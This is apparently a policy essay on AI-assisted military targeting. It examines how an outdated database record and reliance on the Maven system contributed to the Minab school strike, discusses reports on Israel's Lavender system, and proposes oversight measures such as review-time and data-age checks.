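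The school had once been part of a compound belonging to Iran's Revolutionary Guards. Satellite images show separate entrances by early 2016 and a play area by 2017, according to a Washington Post analysis carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). But the military's main targeting database still listed the site as a Guards facility, so this part of the record was about ten years out of date.

The fullest account of what went wrong comes from Bloomberg, which spoke to officials familiar with the Pentagon's investigation. *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) cites Bloomberg as reporting that some intelligence analysts had noticed the changes, but the information never reached the main database. EconoTimes, drawing on the same reporting, adds that Maven included the site among those it recommended for attack on the first day, that some staff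 at US Central Command trusted its recommendations too much, and that specialists in preventing civilian harm did not assess the site. Bloomberg linked their absence to staff cuts and decisions about the team's role.

An earlier account attributed the error to people instead. In March, former officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign told Albergotti that the compound had probably been on a list that Central Command had compiled over decades. Reviewers would have looked at it again in the last 24 to 48 hours. If they had noticed anything odd, they would normally have asked for software to compare old and new images, but it is unclear whether anyone did. Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this error, because an internet search could have found the school.

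The two accounts agree about the old record but differ over how much Maven added to the mistake. If the site was already on the list, Maven may have repeated an existing error and included it in the first day's strikes. Its recommendation could still do harm by making an old entry look like a new finding. The evidence for over-reliance is weaker than the evidence for bad data, because the satellite images are public while the claims about over-confidence come from unnamed officials.

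The analysts who had reason to doubt the record were apparently not the people who approved the Minab strike, and the approvers may have seen nothing suspicious, so this may not have been a clear case of automation bias. Training reviewers to be more sceptical would not have helped much if the note about the school was in a system they didn't use. Mutual understanding was therefore the first requirement to fail, because the screen could not show what the database lacked. Calibrated trust may have failed too, if reviewers treated Maven's recommendation as confirmation of the record it was based on.

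Analysts would have had time for a fresh check. Spending five minutes on current images of each of 1,000 sites would take about 83 hours, or just over four hours if 20 analysts split the work. They could have checked fixed targets before the war. The check would have to use new images or public maps, because a second officer reading the same database entry would reach the same wrong answer. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that some targeting experts want software to compare target lists automatically with services such as Google Maps and send anomalies to a person.

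American forces had made similar mistakes without this kind of AI. In 1999 they bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, and officials later blamed maps and databases that did not show its current location. In *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (2026), Crootof compares Minab with a 2015 strike on an Afghan medical facility that killed at least 42 people and a 2021 strike that killed ten misidentified civilians. These cases suggest that Minab could have happened without AI. They also show that the danger was well known when Central Command adopted a system that would work through the lists much faster.

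### What the companies and the Pentagon have said

Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). That could be true in the narrow sense that Maven processed the record correctly. But if Maven recommended a ten-year-old entry without showing the entry's age, it was poorly designed.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that he did not know what role Claude had played, if any. He also said that a human makes the final decision and that he thought this principle "was obeyed here". The Next Web's *Anthropic’s CEO says he doesn’t know if Claude was used* (2026) points out that this is hard to confirm without knowing how the military used the model. Even if a person approved the strike, that person did not catch the error.

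The Pentagon had still not released its findings by 26 November 2026, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). Investigators had submitted them to Central Command in April, and an official quoted by KEYT attributed the delay to the need to examine failures that went back years. In July, lawmakers demanded publication. In October, Bloomberg reported that senior officials planned to wait until after the 3 November midterm elections.

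Because of the delay, Maven's users, including those at other headquarters, can't tell whether to fix the database, the display, the review or all three. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is that nobody checks the results of a strike, because a military that doesn't check can't tell whether its tools are making things better or worse. He also said that militaries don't get features that prevent civilian harm because they rarely ask for them.

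### Lavender and Gospel

Israel's Lavender system helps identify suspected militants in Gaza. In April 2024 the magazine +972 published an investigation of it based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. They said that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 people and that the army knew it had an error rate of about 10%. They also said that reviewers often spent about 20 seconds on each name, mainly to confirm that the target was a man.

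Israel's military disputed this. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts had to examine each target independently. Kahn and colleagues also think the reports of reviews lasting seconds were probably wrong. They attribute the way Israel used Lavender to the level of confidence its commanders accepted, citing a later Washington Post investigation.

The dispute remains open because Israel has not published the review logs. The six officers had direct experience but were anonymous, and they may have described only particular units or weeks. The military has an interest in denying careless reviews, and Kahn and colleagues make their point in a footnote. Both accounts could be partly true if some reviewers took 20 seconds and others much longer.

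If the officers' figures are right, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people were wrongly marked. Confirming that a target is a man would catch few of these mistakes, since most of the people marked were presumably men. Reviewing every name takes about 206 hours at 20 seconds each, or about 6,200 hours at ten minutes each. Fifty analysts working 60 hours a week could finish the longer review in about two weeks, so a large army could have done it, although it would have delayed strikes.

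If Kahn and colleagues are right, the failure happened before the review, in how the commander encoded intent, not in how reviewers calibrated their trust. A commander who accepts lower confidence adds people to the list on weaker evidence, and a careful reviewer who follows the rules will approve many of them. The sign of this would be a growing list with a falling average confidence, even if review times stayed the same.

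Witnesses at a congressional hearing in September 2026 warned that, in American systems, human approval may not be enough to keep control of decisions made with AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

### When every target is lawful

The failures described so far each involved a mistake about a target. Shereshevsky and Shany argue that a team can do great damage without making a mistake, because software removes much of the practical limit on how many lawful targets an army can find. Shereshevsky stresses that this can happen even when everyone acts lawfully and in good faith, and that the danger is greatest where hostility leaves little other reason for restraint.

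The argument holds only if a shortage of targets is what limits the army's strikes. Suppose an army strikes 80 of the 100 lawful targets on its list, and software then expands the list to 1,000. If the army still strikes 80, something else was limiting it, such as missiles, aircraft or its commanders' judgement. If it strikes 800, the short list was limiting it.

Israel's experience fits the second case better. Aviv Kochavi, who led its military until January 2023, said the military used to produce about 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that in the 2021 fighting a machine produced 100 a day, about half of which were attacked. But the 2021 fighting lasted only 11 days, and an army searches harder for targets during a war than in peacetime, so part of the increase would have happened without the machine.

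The war on Iran provides mixed evidence. American forces had reportedly struck 13,000 targets by 6 April, and in July the head of Central Command told Washington that the target list was mostly exhausted, according to sources cited by Axios. This suggests the supply of targets limited the bombing more than the supply of weapons did. But O'Connor compares the commander's message with remarks by American leaders during the wars in Korea and Afghanistan. If those campaigns also ran short of targets, a determined military doesn't need AI to strike nearly everything on its list. Shereshevsky acknowledges that this question is open, since states in bitter urban wars might cause similar destruction with slower methods.

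A longer list from the software could let commanders choose targets with less risk to civilians. But if an army strikes ten times as many targets, the average civilian harm per strike has to fall by 90% to keep the total the same. A military could test whether the software reduces harm by recording how many lawful targets it found, how many it struck, the expected civilian harm of each and the reason for sparing the rest, then comparing units that adopted the software at different times.

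The argument is therefore plausible but unproven, and it applies most strongly to an army with plenty of weapons and little wish to hold back. Accuracy tests would miss the failure it describes, because the team could choose only lawful targets and still defeat the commander's purpose. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that leaders in the Iran war had confused the speed and scale of strikes with military victory. Iran was still attacking American forces and oil tankers nine months later. Counting targets struck made those attacks easier to overlook, though better software might not have stopped them.

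One remedy is to consider whether a strike should happen separately from whether it would be lawful. *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* (Summers, 2026) describes British practice, in which a legal adviser considers lawfulness and a policy adviser considers whether the strike should happen. A lawful strike might still divide a coalition or turn a neighbouring country against a peace settlement. A person needs time to judge whether a strike should happen, which would also limit the number of strikes, so an army under pressure may be tempted to drop this step.

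### Signs a commander can check

Four measurements would have given some warning in these cases. The limits in the table are examples, and commanders should set their own before operations begin.

| Sign | What to record | Reason to pause | Where it mattered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review time per case | Time from opening the evidence to approving the target | Less time than a trained officer needs to look at the evidence | Lavender, if the officers' account is right |
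| Share of advice rejected | Rejections divided by recommendations | A share well below the software's known error rate | Lavender, on the same account |
| Age of data | Time since someone last checked the site against a new source | Any fixed target not checked against recent images | Minab |
| Warnings overridden | Contrary reports, who saw them and how they answered | Any warning about civilians that nobody has answered | Vincennes, Minab and Patriot |

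The rate at which reviewers reject software's advice is useful only alongside the software's error rate. If the software is wrong about 10% of the time and reviewers reject 1% of its recommendations, they accept at least nine wrong ones in every 100. A 1% rejection rate would be reasonable if the software were wrong 1% of the time and reviewers rejected the right cases. Planting errors among the recommendations can test whether reviewers reject the right ones, for the reasons given by the laboratory work on automation bias.

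Officers can also improve their review figures without reviewing targets properly. A reviewer can leave a case open while he gets coffee, and an analyst can mark a record as checked without looking at a new image. Supervisors could require analysts to attach the image and its date, and could repeat a random sample of reviews themselves. Average review times can also mislead, because a headquarters that spends ten minutes on most targets may spend 15 seconds on those it adds just before a deadline.

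A record of overridden warnings must also include reports that never reached the person deciding. At Minab, analysts elsewhere had noticed the school, but a log of the warnings that the strike's approvers dismissed might have been empty. A headquarters should therefore search the other intelligence systems for notes about a site before approving an attack on it, and delay the strike if it can't search them.

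To detect the first two signs, a military also needs to know when it used AI. After American strikes on Iraq and Syria in February 2024, a spokesperson told Airwars that the military could not tell whether specific strikes had relied on machine learning. Without that information, investigators can't compare AI-assisted strikes with others or work out how often officers rejected the software's advice. Maven's users could fix this by adding each recommendation, the data behind it and the name of the person who approved it to the strike's record.
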